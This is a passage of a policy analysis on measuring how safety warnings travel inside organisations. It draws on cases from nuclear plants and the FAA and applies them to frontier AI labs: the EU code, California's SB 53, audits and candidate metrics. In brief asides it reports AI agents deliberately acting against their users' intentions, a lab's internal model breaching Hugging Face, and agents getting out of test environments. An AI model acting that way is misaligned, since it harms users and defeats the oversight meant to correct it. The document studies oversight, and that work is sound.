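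The team therefore took the results back to the engineers and asked what the results meant, interviewing supervisors and other staff separately. It found, for example, that supervisors lacked the resources for their growing responsibilities, which it could not have seen from the scores. Carroll was on the team, so this is not an independent test of the method, but asking staff to explain the results is a sensible way to use a survey when nobody knows what a healthy score is.

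The NRC's record shows how hard it is to set a threshold. It has intervened at plants where about 25% of workers expected retaliation and at others where only 6% said they could not use a particular channel without fear. In 2015, 13% of the NRC's own staff said they could not report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal, according to Lochbaum. The questions differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the organisations, but they suggest that a regulator should not treat any one percentage as proof of a bad culture.

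Regulators have also been slow to act on what they knew. Critics attacked the NRC for not intervening at Millstone when problems first surfaced. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, workers complained of a chilled environment in 2006, and a survey late that year found problems in two departments, but the NRC did not send its letter until January 2009. The delay was partly defensible, because allegations had fallen in 2007 before rising again. Waiting for a clear trend spares a regulator from sending many unnecessary letters, but it may delay action by two years.

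The FAA's delays are harder to defend. The DOT Office of Inspector General examined 34 allegations of undue pressure on Boeing employees who inspect aircraft for the FAA. The agency had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing caused some of the delay by leaving out details the FAA needed. Even so, waits this long give inspectors little reason to report pressure again.

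The FAA also had an information silo. In August 2023, some of its managers proposed letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again, without knowing that colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure on the people who would issue them. The official who drafted the proposal said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved, but auditors found in the official's own 737 data that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. Five months before the proposal, the FAA had put the groups that oversee Boeing under the same management to get a complete view of the company. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the inspector general opened a new audit in November 2026 of how the agency supervises aircraft manufacturers.

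## What AI labs could measure, audit and publish

Nobody inspects communication inside AI labs as closely as the NRC does inside nuclear plants. But the law now requires some labs to run reporting channels, and in 2026 researchers proposed audits in which outsiders would interview staff and read internal records.

### What the law requires now

The most direct rule is Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 code of practice for companies that offer the most advanced AI models in the EU. Companies that sign it promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the measure gives seven examples of signs that a company has one. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff. People can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. Anonymous surveys find that staff know the reporting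 channels and feel comfortable raising concerns. Staff use those channels, and the company acts on what they report. The company also reminds workers every year of its whistleblower policy and doesn't retaliate against anyone who goes to the authorities.

This measure covers blocked communication well, but its requirements are loose. The items are only examples, so a company could satisfy the measure without running a survey, and the code sets no threshold for a healthy score. Signing is voluntary because the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026, and it can ask a signatory for records of its key decisions about risk. The public sees much less, since signatories only have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and in some cases they don't have to publish even the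 summaries.

Two other measures relate to the remaining warning signs. Under Measure 8.1, companies should assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks, so an inspector could notice if one of those posts was empty. Measure 8.2 includes access to information among the resources people in those posts need.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive adds an enforceable minimum. A company with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel and, within three months, tell anyone who reports a problem what it is doing in response. Since August 2026 the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

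California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, added a section to the state's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, that requires large AI developers to let certain employees report anonymously that the company's work poses a catastrophic danger or breaks the state's rules on advanced AI. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. OpenAI's former directors complained that executives told them too little, and this rule gives a board some information that executives can't lawfully withhold.

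SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow, though. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects employees who report catastrophic risk only if they are responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, which could mean a handful of people or much of the staff. It leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, though the employee can also sue.

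The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring might not have qualified for whistleblower protection, because they would have struggled to argue beforehand that it threatened 50 lives. Their case would have been stronger if the poor monitoring had also broken a promise in the company's published safety framework. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection.

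SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. This requirement did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. From January 2027 the state must publish anonymised annual reports on these incidents, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (Fisher Phillips). Those reports may show how many incidents there were, but probably not which labs had them or who at those labs knew about the danger.

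New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York's older whistleblower law may matter more for employees, because it covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger to even one person. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a law that Illinois has also passed on safety frameworks and incident reports.

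Congress could override all of these state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

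*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. The checking is so far the weaker part, and Ziosi and colleagues say the state needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents. The ASSURE Act, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB*, though he thinks it has technical problems to fix.

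### What ratings of written policies show

Without auditors inside the labs, outsiders mostly rate the labs' own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. On risk culture, 8 of the 12 scored 10% or less.

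The median score for governance as a whole, which includes risk culture, was 20%. A company that matched the highest score on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying what others already promise. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared labs' 2025 frameworks with Measure 8.3. Anthropic's framework provided for anonymous reports to the board and prohibited contract terms that could discourage staff from speaking up. OpenAI's framework gave employees summaries of safety test results and committed the company to tracking and investigating every report of a possible violation. The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention internal reporting or protection from retaliation, and the institute found no published framework from three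 Chinese developers.

Written policies show who is supposed to decide. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company's leaders reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group and lets a board committee reverse the leaders' decision. A reader can then ask whether the committee has ever reversed one.

But a policy can't show what happens when somebody uses it. OpenAI's promise to investigate reports would have reassured a reader in 2025, but executives still put the schedule first when two employees warned them about monitoring. A low score can also mislead, since Google probably has reporting channels that its framework for dangerous AI capabilities doesn't mention. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality.

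Using these documents in law may also make them less informative. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less, for example by replacing "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues found a lot of this language, and some companies had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why. Their study doesn't show that legal risk was the reason.

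For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about the agents they used internally. METR studied what the agents might do, but did not rate how well staff passed on warnings about them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that assessing a company periodically looks much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. Periodic assessment of the company is also the right approach to communication, since a lab's reporting lines don't belong to any one model.

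### Audits with access to staff and records

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole company. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The paper warns that an accurate audit of one product can give a false picture of the company. OpenAI's breach six months later is an example. An internal prototype model did most of the damage, and a review of ChatGPT would not have covered it.

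The paper sets out four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit justifies. Higher levels rely less on what the company says about itself.

| Level | Length | Evidence about the organisation | Rough cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, company statements, interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
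| 2 (moderate) | Months | Escalation logs, release checklists, past incidents, interviews across several teams | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Any decision or process, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of cheating |

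Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could properly study communication, because it lets the auditor compare the rules with staff accounts of what happens. For example, an auditor could read OpenAI's rule on who may stop a test, and then ask the people on call whether they would use it.

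Interviews are also a good way to find important records that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose a lab's teams record 2,000 instances of unusual behaviour by agents in three months, and an auditor reads 100 of them at random. The auditor has only a 5% chance of reading any particular record, including one that later turns out to matter. Asking 40 engineers which of their findings nobody acted on might locate that record faster, provided they trust the auditor.

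The paper suggests reviewing slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as a major release or a serious incident. That may be too slow for labs. In 2024 OpenAI closed two safety teams and reassigned the head of a third within six months, so even a half-yearly review could have been out of date before the next one. Labs should also hold a review when a safety team is closed or its head leaves.

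Companies could refuse to show auditors what matters most. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should then assume the worst unless the company has a good reason for refusing. They also want to find alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, and would require such an alternative at level 3. Several of them have a conflict of interest, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from the proposal. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but nobody has yet shown that audited labs have fewer failures. Aviation regulators have also approved a safety system that later reviewers found seriously inadequate.

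### What an investigation should ask

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to log every incident in which agents seriously misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators would run the models, search the training data and interview staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

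METR mainly asks what drove an agent to misbehave and how its training produced that motive. The European code's root-cause analysis covers the model's outputs and the failure of safeguards, but it does not expressly require a company to say who had already seen the problem. A company could therefore fully answer either set of questions without explaining why a warning in May did not reach the people in charge in July.

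Investigators who are already interviewing staff could fill this gap by also asking who first saw the behaviour, whom that person told, what the listener thought it meant, and who could have stopped the work. For the answers to be reliable, the investigators would also need to choose whom to interview and which weeks to cover. The outside investigators of OpenAI's breach did not choose which weeks they covered.

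### Eight candidate measures

An auditor could also track communication in years when nothing goes wrong. The table lists some measures that a lab could start collecting now.

| Measure | Data source | Evidence behind it | How a lab could game it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days until someone who can stop the work hears of a hazard | Team trackers, alert logs, messages | OpenAI's leaders did not know in July what a team saw in May | Record observations late or not at all | Board and auditor; the slowest cases to the regulator |
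| Share of concerns that get a written answer with reasons within 30 days | Log of concerns | Columbia's engineers misunderstood why they got no pictures | Send form letters | The person who raised the concern, board, auditor |
| Serious findings still open after 90 days | Audits, test results, post-mortems | Old, known problems at Texas City and Davis-Besse; a large backlog before one bad nuclear shutdown | Close findings on paper or lower their severity | Board and regulator in detail; the total to the public |
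| Safety posts vacant or reassigned with no named successor | Personnel records, list of safety duties | Accidents after reorganisations at chemical plants; counts of departures predict little | Name someone who lacks time or authority | Everyone |
| Internal reports and external allegations, counted separately | Hotline and regulator's records | Busier hotlines went with fewer later lawsuits; allegations helped forecast problems at nuclear sites | Solicit trivial reports; frighten people out of going outside | Board and regulator |
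| Anonymous survey run by an outsider | Staff and contractors | Modest link with the next year's problems at US nuclear sites | Coach staff; hold the survey after good news | Staff and board; results for large groups to the public |
| Tests paused for safety, and pauses that managers overruled | Release checklists, decision records | Any sailor on a carrier's deck can halt flights; untested as a predictor | Pause tests that don't matter | Board and auditor |
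| Time a planted warning takes to reach the right team | Drill run by an auditor | Groups overlook facts that only one member knows | Tip off staff about the drill | Board and auditor |

The evidence comes almost entirely from other industries, so these are candidate measures for AI labs to try. If staff follow OpenAI's new escalation rules, the company would have records for several of these measures.

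The first measure depends heavily on how delays are counted. At OpenAI the delay was at least 40 days, from about 26 May to 5 July. If 99 other warnings had arrived within a day, the average delay would have been 1.4 days, so the board needs to see the slowest cases. Warnings that never arrive have no delay to record, and an audit based on what leaders remember would miss them. An auditor should therefore start from what teams observed, follow each observation forward and count any that haven't arrived as still delayed.

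If a lab collected only one of these measures, the number of open findings would be a good choice. Most labs probably have the data already, the count doesn't depend on anyone's mood, and it covers cases like Texas City, where the leaders had heard the warning. It needs a fixed rule for severity, and someone outside the team should approve any downgrade. Whether employees get a written answer is less informative, because OpenAI's executives did answer the two employees. But a reply with reasons at least lets the employee challenge those reasons and the board read them.

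Measuring whether safety posts are filled is useful even if it predicts nothing, because having nobody with the power to stop a release is itself a problem. A lab could promise to name a successor within a week of a vacancy, so that outsiders don't have to learn of the change from LinkedIn, as they did at OpenAI.

The drill, like the alarm tests that British chemical regulators count, finds faults before anyone depends on the system. An auditor might give a tester an invented finding about an agent, ask the tester to report it in the usual way, and check who has heard of it ten days later. The finding could be one that no single team clearly owns, like OpenAI's July incident, which fell between security and alignment. Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and the auditor should call off the drill before anyone delays real work for it.

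Labs would learn more from surveys if they all asked the same questions every year instead of each designing its own, because they could compare the results. The Health Foundation, a British charity, advises hospitals to check that comparison data exist before choosing a survey, and warns that a single survey gives only a snapshot.

### What an alarm would be worth

Suppose that serious failures occur in 5% of lab-years (one lab observed for one year), and that some combination of these measures raises an alarm before 70% of the failures but also in 30% of lab-years without one. These figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

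In 1,000 lab-years there would be 50 failures, and the signal would flag 35 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 285 of the other 950 years. The estimated risk of a failure would therefore rise from 5% to about 11% after an alarm (35 out of 320) and fall to about 2% without one (15 out of 680).

A regulator who could audit only some of the labs should start with those that raised an alarm, since their risk is about five times that of the others. But an alarm would be a poor reason to shut a lab down, because nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. Labs without an alarm would still need the usual tests, since they would account for 15 of the 50 failures.

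Whether to follow up every alarm depends on how much the follow-ups cost and how many failures they prevent. A level 2 audit costs roughly $1 million, so 320 audits would cost about $320 million. If they prevented a fifth of the 35 failures that the signal flagged, the audits would have cost about $46 million per failure prevented. That is far less than the $1 billion of damage that California counts as catastrophic, but more than a minor data leak would cost.

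Finding out whether the signal worked would take a long time. If each lab had a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, five labs would have one every four years on average, and ten in about 40 years. Labs could learn sooner by checking the measures against less serious events, such as agents getting out of a test environment, though a measure that predicts those may not predict a disaster.

### Gaming, privacy and secrecy

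Gaming would weaken the signal most at the labs that inspectors most need to find. In the invented example, suppose troubled labs learn to look healthy, so the signal catches only 40% of failures and still raises false alarms in 30% of years without a failure. The risk of failure would then be about 7% after an alarm and about 4% without one, a difference that hardly justifies collecting the data.

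The Health Foundation advises against making culture surveys compulsory, because they encourage open discussion only when staff take part willingly. One way to respect this is to require labs to run a survey and discuss the results with staff, without setting a target score. Auditors should choose which records to sample without telling the lab in advance, and managers' bonuses shouldn't depend on any of these numbers. Labs could still game these measures, but faking an escalation log, a set of interviews and a drill so that they all agree is harder than improving one score.

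Some measures raise stronger privacy objections than others. A level 3 auditor would have continuous access to internal messages about safety, and employees who knew this might move difficult conversations to the phone. Auditors would do better to start with records that staff already write for colleagues, such as trackers and incident logs. The auditor could see names while the board saw only counts. Only the personnel department needs to know that an engineer left because of illness.

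Lawyers will object that a written record of unanswered warnings would help anyone who sues the lab. They have a point, because staff who expect a court to read their words may write less, and the measures would then show fewer problems because people had stopped recording them. California's rule on informing directors could have the same effect if managers steer concerns away from the official channel to keep the board from formally learning of them.

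The law can reduce this risk. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In the United States, litigants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the underlying facts. AI law could treat audit reports the same way. It shouldn't also protect the underlying records, because a company could then hide evidence from its victims by putting it in an audit file. Brundage and colleagues similarly call for legal protection of good-faith auditing, without a gap in liability.

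Anonymity is hard to protect in small teams, and leaving their results out of a report may not be enough. Suppose a lab publishes that 12 of its 40 safety staff are afraid to raise concerns. It withholds the result for a team of four but publishes results for the other teams, in which 8 of 36 people are afraid. Anyone can subtract and find that all four people in the small team are afraid. An outsider who runs the survey should check for this before releasing anything, and could combine results from several years or several labs. Hotlines have the same problem, because if only three people knew about a flaw, an anonymous report of it must have come from one of them. The best protection in such cases is a rule against retaliation with a heavy penalty for the company, and a $10,000 fine is too small.

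Labs could publish most of these measures without exposing trade secrets. For example, reporting that 11 serious findings have been open for more than 90 days doesn't reveal how a lab trains its models. Some details do need protection, such as those of an unfixed security flaw. Auditors could read these at the lab under a confidentiality agreement, and the lab could delay publication until it has fixed the flaw.

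Readers also need to know whether the missing material matters. METR stated at the top of its Frontier Risk Report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. An auditor of a lab's communication could do the same and list any records or interviews the lab refused to provide.
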